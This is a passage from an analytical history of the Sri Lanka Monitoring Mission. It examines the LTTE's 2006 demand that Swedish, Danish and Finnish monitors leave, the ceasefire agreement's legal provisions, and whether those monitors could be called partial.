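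The government in Colombo supported Norway's request for six months. Its peace secretariat called a one-month changeover "highly impractical", AFP reported in Lanka Business Online's *Tigers' demand on EU truce monitors 'impractical'* (2006). In another statement, the government called the limit a "hostile deadline" and urged the mission to continue its work, according to Lanka Business Online. The government's own lobbying for the ban had helped to undermine the monitors' position.

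The five Nordic states opened talks in Oslo on 29 June, according to The Daily Star's *Truce monitors hold crisis talks* (2006). Senanayake, who interviewed Henricsson, reported in *SLMM chief asks whether LTTE wants to terminate CFA* that the states agreed the monitors would continue until further notice. The LTTE meanwhile moved its deadline to 1 September.

The date of that extension is uncertain. Senanayake gives 22 June and attributes it to strong international pressure. But on 22 June Brattskar was still telling other ambassadors that he had one month, and the American cable repeated this on 23 June. Senanayake's article also dates the Nordic meeting to 25 June instead of 29 June, so its dates for that week are unreliable. If the Nordic states did discuss the September deadline in Oslo, as the article reports, the LTTE had already extended it by 29 June. It had certainly done so by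 21 July, when a Swedish envoy asked it to reconsider.

The EU's first step against the LTTE was a statement in September 2005. *The EU Ban on the LTTE*, a comment by the Indian research institute IDSA, and Ilankai Tamil Sangam's *EU and the LTTE* (2005) both date it to Monday 26 September. The British embassy in Colombo published it on Tuesday 27 September, and the EU itself later cited it by the Tuesday date. The Council's own decision is the best evidence for the date of the listing.

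| Event | Date | Other dates given |
|---|---|---|
| EU stops receiving LTTE delegations | 26 September 2005 | 27 September, when the statement appeared in Colombo |
| EU lists the LTTE | 29 May 2006; in force 31 May | 30 May (Sørbø and colleagues) |
| LTTE refuses monitors from EU states | By 8 June 2006 | 21 June, when it put the demand to Brattskar |
| Nordic states meet in Oslo | 29 June 2006 | 25 June (Senanayake); 28 June (as planned on 21 June) |
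| LTTE extends the deadline to 1 September | After 22 June 2006, probably by 29 June | 22 June (Senanayake) |

The extension gave the mission about five more weeks. Norway had a little over ten weeks from 21 June, less than half the time it had asked for, to replace almost two-thirds of the monitors.

### Whether to stay

Henricsson publicly resisted the demand. "We are not here as EU representatives," he told Senanayake, and he wondered whether the LTTE wanted to end the ceasefire. But officials were privately preparing for his departure. His chief of staff, Tommy Lakenmyr, also a Swede, was about to finish his term, and Norway considered replacing Lakenmyr with a Norwegian who could lead the mission until it found a new head.

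The mission could have tested the LTTE's demand by leaving the EU monitors where they were. The LTTE had said that it could not guarantee their safety after 1 September, but it had not threatened to harm them, and Henricsson did not expect it to send snipers. The mission's spokesman, Thorfinnur Omarsson, asked through Reuters what the demand meant. In The Daily Star's *Let truce monitors stay*, he described opinions ranging from pulling out the whole mission to ignoring the LTTE and working as normal. He said the final decision was up to the three governments.

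Sweden first tried to persuade the LTTE to let the monitors stay, sending its ambassador-at-large, Anders Oljelund, to Kilinochchi on 21 July. The LTTE turned him down. Tamilselvan had already told Reuters that the LTTE would reconsider only if the EU took it off the list. The EU was due to review its list every six months, and the next regular review was about three months after the deadline. To meet the LTTE's condition in time, Sweden would have had to persuade the rest of the EU to reverse its decision almost at once, while the violence that had prompted the listing was getting worse.

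The Daily Star's *LTTE ultimatum may push monitors out* carried a Reuters interview in which Oljelund gave the strongest argument against the monitors staying. He reasoned that if the LTTE would not guarantee their safety, it did not accept them, and without that acceptance they could not work properly even if nobody attacked them. A monitor could hardly look into a complaint or chair a local committee if the LTTE refused to talk to them.

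But Oljelund also said publicly that Sweden would have to withdraw if it did not get a guarantee. The LTTE therefore no longer had to threaten anyone or turn anyone back at a checkpoint. It could get the Swedes out by continuing to withhold the guarantee.

By then the ceasefire was collapsing. On 20 July the LTTE closed an irrigation sluice at Mavil Aru, south of Trincomalee, cutting off water to about 60,000 people in government territory. The government answered with air strikes and, at the end of the month, a ground offensive. Finland and Denmark announced on 28 July that they would withdraw, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *Europe to withdraw troops* (2006). Sweden followed on 1 August, the day after a senior LTTE official had called the ceasefire "null and void". Finnish officials told American diplomats that Finland was withdrawing because the LTTE no longer welcomed EU members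 in the mission, according to a cable published by Scoop.

Sweden's choice became harder once Finland and Denmark had decided to withdraw. The mission was set to shrink to 35 members, and any Swedes who stayed would have been the only monitors defying the LTTE. The three states would have been in a stronger position if they had announced together in early July that they were staying. The LTTE would then have had to accept them, obstruct them openly or use force against unarmed people. It might well have chosen obstruction, and the governments would have been risking their own citizens' lives in a country returning to war.

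In The Sunday Times' *Et tu Danes?*, the Sri Lankan government's spokesman, Keheliya Rambukwella, accused Finland and Denmark of caving in to a terrorist group. Human Rights Watch criticised the three states for withdrawing monitors when civilians needed more of them. It noted that the states had apparently agreed to leave without the government's consent, although changes to the Ceasefire Agreement required both parties to agree.

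### The search for replacements

The mission had wanted 25 per cent more monitors as violence rose, even before it lost any, Lanka Business Online reported. That would have brought it to about 70. It now had to find 37 monitors just to maintain its existing size.

The LTTE's rule excluded all 25 EU members, along with the United States and Canada, which had listed it separately. Any other country also had to be acceptable to Colombo and willing to send unarmed people into a war. "There is no queue of nations who want to join the mission," Henricsson observed. Norway explored whether Switzerland and other non-EU countries could take part. Switzerland was an obvious choice because it had hosted the Geneva talks in February and already had monitors in Aceh. Sørbø and colleagues do not explain why nothing came of these approaches, but the parties would have had to amend article 3.5 for any of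 these states as they were returning to war.

Rambukwella said in late July that some Asian countries were willing to send monitors, but he would not name them. In August, according to the Sunday Observer's *Following EU pull out* (2006), he spoke of offers from countries with close relations to Sri Lanka, which the government would consider and pass on to Norway. President Rajapaksa had wanted to bring Asian states into the mission since January, and the departure of the EU monitors gave him another chance to propose it. But the LTTE had just rejected 37 monitors because of their governments' policies. It was unlikely to accept replacements from states that Colombo described as its friends, and none of these countries joined the mission.

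That left Iceland and Norway, the two Nordic states outside the EU. Iceland promised to send more people, but with no army it had few to offer. Its contingent appears to have grown from four to five. American diplomats in Iceland thought that the death or injury of even one Icelander could seriously damage the country's plans to double its peacekeeping by 2008, according to another cable that Scoop published. Norway had 16 monitors in the mission and offered ten more. This brought the total to about 30, a net loss of 27 people, nearly half the mission's strength.

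Norway could have sent more than ten monitors. Sørbø and colleagues found two reasons why it did not. Fighting had made effective monitoring difficult anyway, and Norway deliberately left some posts empty to show the LTTE the consequences of its decision.

This probably put little pressure on the LTTE. Most of the mission's rulings had gone against the LTTE, so a smaller mission would give it fewer to answer. The empty posts also harmed the government, which had opposed the refusal, and civilians, who had no say in it. At the end of 2006, however, both parties asked Norway to increase the number of monitors, so the LTTE evidently still saw some use in them, or at least wanted to appear to.

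Norway also considered leaving. It stayed because it thought it could limit the harm of the war, and because the monitors might be useful again if the fighting reached another stalemate. During August the mission gathered its staff in Colombo, and on 24 August those who remained went back to their districts, according to The Sunday Times (2006). The EU monitors were due to leave by the end of the month. Henricsson handed over to Lars Solvberg, a former head of the Norwegian army, and warned that satisfying both sides was a "mission impossible", as The Daily Star's *New head prepares for mission impossible* (2006) reported.

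## Who had the right to refuse a monitor

The LTTE had no legal right to remove the Swedish, Danish and Finnish monitors in 2006, but the monitors could not work without its protection. A party has a legal right to refuse a monitor if an agreement or a legal rule requires the other parties to accept its objection. It has practical power if it can stop a monitor from working, regardless of the agreement. The Sri Lankan government had some legal grounds for refusing individual monitors, while the LTTE relied almost entirely on practical power.

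### The clauses on composition and amendment

Article 3.5 of the *Agreement on a Ceasefire* reads: "The SLMM shall be composed of representatives from the Nordic countries." Under article 4.3, the government and the LTTE could change this only "by mutual agreement of both Parties". Because article 3.5 names no individual country and sets no quota, the mix of Nordic nationalities could change without an amendment. Adding a country from outside the group, or formally excluding a Nordic one, required both parties to agree.

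The parties had a say over only one member of the mission, its head. Under article 3.2, Norway appointed the head "subject to acceptance by the Parties", which is why it consulted them before choosing Henricsson. But the clause covers only the appointment and gives a party no way to withdraw its acceptance later.

Norway and the government signed the second document, the status agreement of 18 March 2002. The LTTE did not, probably because only a government could grant the monitors immunity from its courts. But the preamble, as reproduced in Tamilnation's *Status of Mission Agreement on the Establishment of Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission* (2002), records that the LTTE had declared in writing that it was willing to implement every part of the agreement. The LTTE had therefore accepted duties under a document that Norway and the government could amend without it.

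The status agreement was also slightly stricter about nationality than the Ceasefire Agreement, because it limited recruitment to "citizens of the Nordic countries". Norway might just have argued that a Swiss officer it hired was a representative from a Nordic country, but he would not have been a citizen of one. To bring in Swiss monitors, the parties would have had to amend the Ceasefire Agreement, and Norway and the government would have had to amend the status agreement. *Departing EU monitors spell doom for Lankan peace talks* (Perera, 2006) reports that the mission's spokesman, Omarsson, likewise said in June 2006 that replacements would have to come from Nordic countries outside the EU unless the parties amended article 3.5.

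| Change to the SLMM | Who had to agree |
|---|---|
| A Nordic state withdraws its monitors | That state alone |
| A Nordic state sends more monitors | That state and Norway, as organiser |
| Switzerland sends monitors | Switzerland, Norway, the government and the LTTE |
| A new head of mission takes over | Norway, the government and the LTTE |
| The Ceasefire Agreement ends, and the mission's mandate with it | The government or the LTTE alone, on 14 days' notice |

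These rules made it much easier for the mission to shrink than to replace the people it lost.

### Whether the withdrawal amended the agreement

Henricsson thought the LTTE was trying to rewrite the deal. "You cannot take a bilateral agreement and change parts of it unilaterally," he told Senanayake. The strongest argument for his view is that both parties had accepted a mission from all five Nordic states and had worked with it for four years. The LTTE's rule would in effect have changed "the Nordic countries" to "the Nordic countries outside the EU", and the government had never agreed to that.

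The text of the agreement does not support treating the withdrawal itself as an amendment. A mission of Norwegians and Icelanders was still Nordic. Denmark, Finland and Sweden were not parties to the Ceasefire Agreement, and nothing in it obliged them to send anyone, so they did not need Colombo's permission to leave. Human Rights Watch complained that the three states were apparently leaving without Colombo's agreement. That complaint works better as a political criticism, since the government was about to lose most of the monitors and had no say.

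The LTTE's demand is harder to defend than the withdrawal. Article 3.9 made both parties responsible for protecting "all SLMM members", and article 3.10 required them to ensure the monitors' freedom of movement. As long as Sweden kept monitors in the mission, the LTTE had both duties towards them. Refusing to protect them after its deadline of 1 September would have broken the agreement. The three states withdrew their monitors by the end of August, so the LTTE never had to carry out that refusal.

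Amending article 3.5 would have been the regular way to keep the mission at full size, but talks about Swiss monitors could easily have expanded to cover the whole truce. A former head of mission told Sørbø and colleagues that changing the Ceasefire Agreement "would have been like opening Pandora's box". According to Perera, Rajapaksa's government had been pressing for amendments since it took office in November 2005.

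The LTTE had the right to end the agreement unilaterally on two weeks' notice. It could therefore lawfully remove all 57 monitors, but not just 37 chosen by nationality. Henricsson described the agreement as a package that a party could take or leave. Even so, the right to end the agreement probably strengthened the LTTE's demand to remove the 37, because Norway had to consider what the LTTE might do if the EU monitors stayed.

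When the government used the same right in January 2008, the mission lost its legal basis, as Norway recognised in *Norway regrets the Government of Sri Lanka's decision to terminate*.

### Refusing one person: the case of Tryggve Tellefsen

A host government can refuse individual diplomats under article 9 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. It may declare a diplomat unwelcome, or *persona non grata*, at any time and without giving reasons. The sending state must then recall the diplomat or end their duties.

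Sri Lanka's right to use this power against monitors is less certain. The status agreement gave them the immunities and privileges of diplomats under the Vienna Convention, but it contained no clause on refusing members. Norway could have argued that the government had granted only immunities, and had also promised to facilitate the smooth entry and exit of the mission's international staff. The government could have replied that diplomatic immunity comes with the host's power to refuse diplomats, because a host that cannot arrest or prosecute someone needs another remedy, usually sending the person home. The government's argument seems stronger. The LTTE could not have made it, because only states have this power.

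The government came closest to testing the question in 2003. Tellefsen, a retired Norwegian major general, took over the mission that March. Both parties had asked the SLMM to find ways of preventing clashes at sea. In April he proposed that the navy recognise the Sea Tigers as "a de facto naval unit", and he marked areas on a map where the Sea Tigers could train and fire live ammunition. According to the Sunday Times' *Navy chief gets tough on SLMM issue*, the proposal angered the armed forces and the opposition and worried India.

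On 16 October a fishing boat reported a suspicious ship about 250 nautical miles north-east of Mullaitivu, which is on the LTTE's stretch of coast. The navy thought the ship was carrying arms and sent gunboats. A monitor on one of them, Olli Vasenius, learned the purpose of the trip from the commanding officer and told the SLMM's headquarters by satellite telephone. The mission then asked the LTTE whether it had a ship in the area. When his gunboat arrived the next morning, the ship had gone.

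Tellefsen's part in this is unclear. The Sunday Times reported that he admitted to the defence minister and the navy commander that he had telephoned the LTTE himself. But according to an embassy cable published in the Daily Mirror's *President demands removal of chief monitor* (2011), he told the American ambassador that his office had made a mistake and that the duty officer had failed to brief him in time. In both accounts he denied intending to warn the LTTE, and the defence minister told the embassy that the leak was inadvertent.

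President Kumaratunga did not accept that explanation. On 23 October she summoned Norway's ambassador, Brattskar, and gave him a letter for his prime minister. Dawn's *Chandrika calls for sacking of monitor* (2003) confirms the date. In the letter she asked Norway to remove Tellefsen at once, expressing "serious doubts about his impartiality". She relied on her constitutional powers as head of state, head of the government and commander-in-chief. She did not declare him *persona non grata* or mention the parties' right to accept the head of mission. She also ordered the commanders of the army, navy and air force to take no advice or instructions from him.

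Prime Minister Wickremesinghe's ministers were reluctant to support the president's demand, and members of his coalition warned that she was putting the peace process at risk. In the Daily Mirror cable, the American embassy took the view that the president legally controlled foreign policy but the prime minister ran it from day to day. Norway could have answered that Wickremesinghe had signed the Ceasefire Agreement for the government and had not asked for anyone's removal.

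Norway did not insist on this. Tellefsen flew to Oslo for what the mission called consultations, and the president's office asked for a speedy replacement, according to the website OODA Loop. Sørbø and colleagues call this an expulsion, but the US Embassy in Colombo's *Official Informal Number 014* (2004) calls it a recall, which fits better with a trip for consultations and a letter that asked only for his removal. His predecessor, Furuhovde, took over again on 31 January 2004, more than three months after the president's demand. By then Tellefsen was running another monitoring mission, in Jerusalem.

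The president's order to the commanders probably mattered more than her legal position. Tellefsen's rulings on the truce were of little use if the army, navy and air force had orders to ignore him. She objected to only one man, which limited the damage to the mission. Norway replaced one retired Norwegian general with another, and monitors of all five nationalities stayed. Sørbø and colleagues think that Henricsson might also have had to leave early if the EU listing had not ended his term first.

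The navy commander, Daya Sandagiri, said he would no longer carry monitors on special operations against suspected arms ships, though they could still join routine patrols. His decision was hard to reconcile with the status agreement, which entitled monitors to travel on government vessels. But the SLMM had no ships and could not board a gunboat without the navy's cooperation.

### Dependence on the LTTE for safety

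The LTTE's power came mainly from its control of territory. Under the status agreement, the government was responsible for the monitors' security, and the LTTE accepted the same responsibility in the areas it dominated militarily. The unarmed monitors relied on white cars, flags and logos to avoid being shot at. They received helmets, flak jackets and shelters only in 2006 and never got armoured cars, according to Sørbø and colleagues.

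The monitors were at risk from early on. In July 2002 the LTTE held two of them for several hours on a trawler that the navy had asked them to investigate, Dawn reported. Furuhovde called this a serious violation of the truce, but the LTTE's political wing brought the men back. In February 2003 monitors found weapons on an LTTE ship, and its crew blew it up. The monitors escaped by jumping into the sea.

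On 13 January 2006, a bomb damaged four vehicles at the mission's office in Batticaloa, on the east coast. In Finland Abroad's *Nordic countries condemn attack on Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission* (2006), the five contributing states condemned the attack without saying who was responsible, and reminded the parties of their duty to keep the mission safe. The states had no means of protecting it themselves.

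The LTTE showed how it could use this dependence in April 2006, before the EU listed it. Naval monitors had to sail with the Sri Lankan navy, and on 18 April the LTTE wrote to the mission asking them to stop. It complained that navy ships had fired on its coastal bases, warned that it might fire back and said it could not be responsible if monitors were hurt. The mission continued its patrols.

On 10 May the LTTE wrote again and conceded that the decision belonged to the mission. The next day it accused the navy of using monitors as human shields and gave what it called its last warning. All three letters appear in TamilNet's *LTTE Refutes SLMM's Controversial Statement re Sea Rights* (2006).

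The Sea Tigers attacked within hours. One monitor was on the troop carrier and another was on an escort vessel, according to the Sunday Observer (2006). The South Asia Terrorism Portal (2006) recorded that the mission then suspended its monitoring at sea. The government did not object to extra safety measures for the naval monitors, but the LTTE did not answer a request to guarantee their security. In less than four weeks, the LTTE had stopped monitors of every nationality from patrolling with the navy, without formally forbidding it.

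The mission treated the letters as threats. In a statement carried by TamilNet's *LTTE has no rights at sea* (2006), it reminded the LTTE of its duty not to endanger monitors. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Concerned by Major Sea, Air Attacks in Sri Lanka* (2006) reports that Secretary-General Kofi Annan called attacks on vessels carrying monitors unacceptable.

The LTTE had two possible defences, neither of them convincing. It maintained that by warning the monitors it was meeting its responsibility for their safety, but a warning that it might shoot at the ship they were on did not protect them. It could also have pointed out that the status agreement made it responsible only in areas under its military control, and that Henricsson himself had just ruled that the sea belonged to the government. However, the duty to protect monitors in article 3.9 of the Ceasefire Agreement had no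 geographical limit.

The LTTE used much the same method on land that summer. Norway had obtained security guarantees for the mission's staff after the failed talks in Oslo in June, but the LTTE then set a date after which the guarantees would no longer cover monitors from EU countries.

*When the Going Gets Tough*, a study based on a survey of SLMM monitors and interviews with them, concludes that such a mission depends on the parties' goodwill. The LTTE's letters show that a party responsible for monitors' safety can force some of them out by selectively withdrawing its protection, and can present this as a warning instead of a refusal.

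### The letters between the EU and Indonesia

Indonesia and the EU settled the status of the AMM's staff in an exchange of letters, which the EU approved in *Council Decision 2005/765/CFSP* (Council of the European Union, 2005). The letters required the head of mission to inform Indonesia's foreign ministry regularly of the number and names of the mission's staff, but did not make anyone's appointment depend on the ministry's approval. The ministry could still use the names to object to a staff member.

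Indonesia had a legal basis for such an objection. It said in its letter that the arrangement rested on its 1982 law ratifying the 1969 Convention on Special Missions, which covers temporary missions that one state sends to another. Under article 8, the sending state must give the host the names of its intended members, and the host may decline any of them without giving reasons. Article 12 allows the host to declare a member unwelcome later, again without explanation. The convention deals with refusals person by person, but because the host need not give reasons, it could decline every Swede on the list.

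The EU would have had good arguments against that. It is not a state, so the convention did not plainly govern its mission, and the letters did not repeat the right to decline members. Indonesia had also promised to respect the AMM's autonomy and its "unitary nature", and accepting Finns while rejecting Swedes would have treated the mission as a collection of national teams. The letters left disputes to diplomacy alone, so no court could have settled the disagreement.

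The AMM could also have replaced monitors of a rejected nationality much more easily than the SLMM. The letters defined a sending state as any EU member, other European state or contributing ASEAN country that had seconded staff to the mission. If Indonesia had refused Swedish monitors, the EU could have sent people from any of its 24 other members without amending the letters, though the mission might have struggled to replace Sweden's money and equipment.

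Indonesia accepted full responsibility for the monitors' security throughout Aceh. This gave it some of the practical power that the LTTE had in its own territory, since it could have declared a district too dangerous or failed to provide an escort. The letters reduced that risk by making any specific security measure Indonesia proposed subject to the head of mission's agreement. They also guaranteed free movement in the province, except in zones that Indonesian law restricted for national security.

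Indonesia had a simpler way to end the whole mission. The letters were due to expire on 15 March 2006 unless both sides agreed to extend them, for up to six months. The government in Aceh therefore only had to withhold its consent, whereas in Sri Lanka a party had to give notice to end the monitoring. The AMM stayed until 15 December 2006, three months longer than the original letters allowed, so Indonesia must have agreed to more than it had first promised.

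GAM was not a party to the letters. It did not receive the list of names under them, was not responsible for the monitors' safety and had no vote on extending the arrangement. If it had objected to monitors from a particular country, it would have had to either persuade Indonesia or the EU to remove them or stop handing over its weapons.

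## Whether a government's acts make its monitors partial

The LTTE had no legal right to remove 37 monitors because of their nationality, but its complaint about them could still have been fair. Its leaders made their argument in pieces, over several statements in June and July 2006. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Monitors must be neutral between the parties.
2. By listing the LTTE, the EU took the government's side.
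3. Sweden, Denmark and Finland shared in that decision.
4. Therefore Swedish, Danish and Finnish monitors were no longer neutral.

The conclusion also depends on monitors taking on their governments' partiality, which the LTTE treated as obvious. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, but the rest is stronger than Henricsson suggested when he told Senanayake that the demand had "no rationale".

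### The case for the LTTE's complaint

Nobody disputed that monitors should be neutral. In *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring*, which draws on more than 100 interviews about Sri Lanka and three other conflicts, Verjee (2025) explains that monitors are supposed to help by producing information that distrustful parties can both believe. If one party thinks the monitors favour the other, the monitors' reports lose most of their value.

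A neutral monitor applies the same rules to both parties, so it will rule more often against the one that breaks them more often. The SLMM ruled against the LTTE in 92 per cent of the cases where it found a violation, and Sørbø and colleagues count 1,743 cases of child recruitment among them.

The LTTE's chief negotiator, Anton Balasingham, gave the best argument that the EU had taken a side. In an interview reproduced in TamilNet's *EU ban, one-sided and counterproductive* (2006), he pointed out that the two parties had entered the truce as military equals and the talks as equals in status. Both had since broken the truce, yet the EU had banned the LTTE and given the government only "gentle admonitions". He predicted that the ban would encourage hardliners around President Rajapaksa to try to crush the LTTE by force.

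The EU could reply that it had listed the LTTE for its involvement in terrorist acts, and a government can condemn a movement's methods without taking any view on whether Tamils should have their own state. But Balasingham was largely right about the listing's effect, because it helped the government, whatever the EU intended. It froze the LTTE's funds during a truce that placed no limit on the government's purchases of weapons. Henricsson himself said that the listing had led the government to think it had "carte blanche" to take on the rebels, EUobserver reported.

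The three Nordic governments could not disown the decision either, since all 25 members agreed to it, according to AFP's *Norway fears isolation over role in Sri Lanka peace process* (2006). They had hesitated because they worried about their monitors' work, not because they doubted that the LTTE belonged on the list.

Norway had unintentionally strengthened the LTTE's case five months before the demand. It was not in the EU but had chosen to follow the EU's terrorist list. On 4 January 2006 the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Norway’s cooperation with the EU on the fight against terrorism* (2006) that Norway would now follow only the UN's list. The ministry explained that if the EU listed a party to a peace process, the limits on contact with that party could make it hard for Norway to act as a "neutral facilitator". The LTTE could fairly argue that if merely following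 the list could compromise Norway, a state that had helped to write it was in no better position.

Monitors from EU countries could also have given their governments information to use against the LTTE, though the LTTE does not seem to have raised this problem. Sørbø and colleagues mention that monitors sent detailed reports to their own foreign ministries, and that the mission drew its staff in roughly equal numbers from the military, the police and civilian life. Suppose a Danish police officer spent six months in the LTTE's territory, learning who ran what. The officer would report to Copenhagen and then go home to a police force that was now supposed to cooperate with others in the EU against the LTTE. There is no evidence that any monitor passed on information for that purpose. Still, this would have been a better argument than the one the LTTE made, because it would apply even to a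 completely fair monitor.

In slides covering January to May 2006, the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission itself asked whether monitors from EU countries could still work with the LTTE, and whether the LTTE would work with them. Legally, the monitors could, because neither the listing nor the refusal to receive LTTE delegations stopped member states from talking to the group in Sri Lanka. Dawn's *LTTE at odds with EU* (2006) reported that the Swedish envoy Oljelund still met Tamilselvan in July, so a Swedish monitor could certainly ask an LTTE commander about a missing child.

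### Conduct, loyalty and appearance

People who call a monitor partial may mean different things. Suppose a Finnish monitor receives a complaint that the LTTE has abducted a teenager.

- **Conduct** is how she handles the complaint. She is partial if she accepts weaker evidence against the LTTE than she would against the army.
- **Loyalty** is her tie to the government that sent her. She may shade her report because she thinks Helsinki would like it, or because Helsinki can call her home.
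- **Appearance** is what the LTTE can reasonably fear about her, even if she does her job perfectly.

Henricsson's conduct is by far the best publicly documented of any EU monitor's, and the record does not show him favouring the government. In an interview shortly before the listing (Jayasuriya, 2006, *Extra judicial killings hot potato for govt*), he stood by a statement that members of the security forces were involved in unlawful killings. He had softened the wording after the government complained, but he had also given the police a list of cases. He blamed the LTTE for similar killings. He thought only the LTTE could have sent the suicide bomber who attacked Fonseka, but he would not issue a formal ruling until the police gave him the facts.

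Henricsson disappointed the LTTE on one sensitive subject, the status of the forces led by its former eastern commander, known as Karuna. Karuna had broken away in 2004 and was now fighting the LTTE, which wanted the mission to treat his men as government paramilitaries. Henricsson would call them only an "armed group", although the mission's slides record that it had found links between Karuna and the government.

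He remained just as critical of the government after the EU listed the LTTE. In June he signed a seven-page report on how the parties had kept the promises made in Geneva in February. The Sunday Times described it as "highly damning on the Government", and the government tried to keep it from becoming public before the Oslo talks. In August he said in *There Is No Military Solution to This Conflict* (Bastians 2006) that the government had attacked too soon over the closed sluice at Mavil Aru. He rejected its description of the offensive as humanitarian because the fighting had caused about a hundred deaths and driven 30,000 people from their homes. After the air force bombed a site in Mullaitivu, his monitors found no trace of military training there, though he also doubted the LTTE's figure of 61 dead.

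This is good evidence about Henricsson and much weaker evidence about the other 36, because they did not give interviews every few weeks as he did. But when the LTTE asked them to leave, it thanked them for their service and did not accuse them of unfair work.

Henricsson was a very poor example for the LTTE's argument about loyalty, because he had opposed the listing in his April memo and attacked the EU in public when it went ahead. His case shows that a monitor can openly disagree with a policy his government has accepted, but not that he was independent of that government. Sweden had lent him to the mission, and he went home with the rest when Sweden decided to withdraw.

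The LTTE's strongest argument was about the appearance of bias. In many legal systems, a judge steps aside if her employer is in a dispute with one of the parties, even if nobody doubts her honesty and she thinks her employer is in the wrong. Tamilselvan's objection to EU nationals "adjudicating critical matters" rested on the same concern. A reputation for bias also damages monitoring. *Watchdogs of Pause* (Palik 2021), a study of the ceasefire in Yemen based partly on interviews with monitoring officers, identifies two things that hampered the monitors' work, the parties' perception of bias and the quality of the agreement.

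Relying on appearance lets the complaining party control the evidence. Only the LTTE could say whether it had lost confidence, and it could say so whenever this was convenient. Opinion among ordinary Tamils would be a useful check. *Keeping Watch over a Tenuous Ceasefire Far from Easy* (Perera 2003) reports a 2003 poll by the Centre for Policy Alternatives, a research group in Colombo, in which almost 75 per cent of Tamils thought the SLMM was impartial. Across the whole population, 32.1 per cent agreed and 30.1 per cent disagreed. So Tamils trusted the mission far more than other Sri Lankans did, at a time when it already included Swedes, Danes and Finns. The figures that Sørbø and colleagues cite from the same organisation stop in 2005, so they cannot show whether the listing changed Tamils' minds.

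Balasingham also undercut the LTTE's position in the interview where he set out its grievance. He praised a recent statement by the co-chairs, the donors that oversaw international support for the peace process, as balanced because it blamed both parties. The co-chairs were Norway, Japan, the United States and the EU, and two of them had listed the LTTE. He judged their statement on its content, and the LTTE could have judged the monitors' rulings the same way.

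### The ruling on the sea and other motives

The LTTE had accused the mission of partiality before the EU listed the group, and for a different reason. The Ceasefire Agreement left the sea largely unregulated. It banned offensive naval operations but did not mention the Sea Tigers or set rules for how vessels could move, because the subject was too sensitive for both parties and for India. In April 2003 the SLMM under Tellefsen held that the Sea Tigers were part of the military balance behind the truce, and that both sides therefore had to be able to train.

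Henricsson took nearly the opposite view on 11 May 2006, after the Sea Tigers attacked the navy ships with monitors on board. He ruled that the sea around Sri Lanka was a government-controlled area. The mission gave its reason in a press release, which TamilNet carried in full: "Non-state actors cannot rule open sea waters or airspace." It demanded that the LTTE stop all activity at sea, and asked the government only to show restraint. Henricsson later told Sørbø and colleagues that the ruling had been "a very quick decision". His head office had faxed him a text, which he revised while travelling.

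Tamilselvan replied the same day in a letter that TamilNet published. He quoted the 2003 statement back at Henricsson and complained that monitors on navy ships were protecting one side's vessels and not the other's. He added that the mission had not condemned air raids on LTTE territory that day, and he ended by deploring its "partiality".

Much of this was self-serving, since the Sea Tigers had just shot at ships carrying monitors. But Tamilselvan had a point about consistency. If the Sea Tigers were part of the balance of forces in 2003, a later head of mission needed a better reason to deny them any place at sea than that the LTTE was not a state, which had been equally true in 2003. The mission also patrolled the sea only on navy vessels, and Sørbø and colleagues accept that this produced biases. Henricsson suggested bringing boats from Scandinavia, but others had already rejected that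 idea as impractical and politically awkward. The monitors' slides listed contact with the Sea Tigers among the things they could do with more staff.

The June demand does not fit well with the possible explanation that the LTTE wanted revenge for the ruling on the sea and used the listing as an excuse. Its grievance over the ruling was against Henricsson and the whole mission, including the Norwegians and Icelanders, whom it allowed to stay.

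Retaliation against the EU is more plausible. The LTTE had threatened to leave the ceasefire if the EU listed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU adds Tamil Tigers to terrorist blacklist* (2006). IDSA mentions a warning that a ban would drive the LTTE to war, and demonstrations against the ban in Nordic capitals. Balasingham said that a humiliated and isolated leadership might "stiffen its attitude", and that the governments behind the ban could lose their influence over it. Expelling those governments' monitors was one way to reduce that influence. Solheim also told AFP he thought the ban had hardened the LTTE's position (*Norway points finger at EU for Sri Lanka talks breakdown*, 2006).

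The LTTE may also have wanted fewer witnesses. Both sides were preparing for war, and most of the mission's rulings went against the LTTE. Palik found that in Yemen the Houthi rebels prevented monitors from carrying out their mandate when the rebels were in a relatively strong position. If the LTTE's motive was similar, it cited neutrality to justify something it wanted anyway. However, expelling the whole mission would then have made more sense, and the LTTE could do that on two weeks' notice.

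Several kinds of evidence could help to tell a sincere neutrality complaint from retaliation.

| Question | If the complaint was sincere | If it was retaliation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the LTTE raise the monitors' neutrality before the listing? | Probably | Perhaps, as a threat | Tamilselvan said afterwards that it had |
| Did it give Norway time to find replacements? | Yes | Probably not | It offered one month, then extended this to 1 September |
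| Would it accept EU nationals who made no rulings? | Probably | No | Tamilselvan hinted that it might, but Norway does not appear to have tested this |
| Did it apply the same rule to every listing state? | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Would it take the monitors back if the EU reversed the listing? | Yes | Yes | It said it would reconsider |

A sincere complainant would also make the LTTE's offer to reconsider, shown in the last row, since reversing the listing would remove the cause of the complaint. The offer therefore doesn't prove that the LTTE was bargaining.

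Tamilselvan said the LTTE had warned about the mission's neutrality in advance, according to UNI's *LTTE for removal of Denmark, Finland, Sweden members from SLMM*, which took his statement from the LTTE's own website on the day of the demand. A dated letter from before 29 May would be much better evidence, and records of the leadership's discussions would be better still. Those records may never appear, because by the time Sørbø and colleagues did their research, the LTTE's senior leaders were dead and many second-level members were in prison.

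The deadline is the strongest evidence against the LTTE. A party that wanted neutral monitors would want enough of them to do the work, and would give the mediator time to recruit them. But the LTTE applied its rule consistently, and it did not base the demand on anything the 37 had done, although it could have cited its quarrel with Henricsson over the sea. Most likely, the LTTE really believed the three states had joined the other side, and was also too angry to care much what their departure would do to the mission.

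### Norway's two roles

Many Sri Lankans thought Norway was partial to the LTTE. Norway mediated between the parties and also ran the mission that judged them, the SLMM. It appointed the mission's heads, who were in weekly contact with the Norwegian embassy, and supplied more money and monitors than any other state. In December 2005 Sri Lankan officials told the Norwegians that the facilitator and the monitors had to be independent of each other, according to The Sunday Times.

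The objection is serious because mediating and monitoring conflict. A mediator has to keep both parties talking and will often prefer to deal with bad behaviour in private, while a monitor has to record it and may need to publicise it. Sørbø and colleagues give an example from October 2003, when Sri Lankan newspapers reported that the SLMM had identified 23 cases of child recruitment. Solheim, for the mediators, told Hagrup Haukland of the SLMM that there was "room for improvement" in how the mission dealt with the media. Haukland was astonished, because the newspapers had wrongly named the mission as their source and he had expected Solheim's support.

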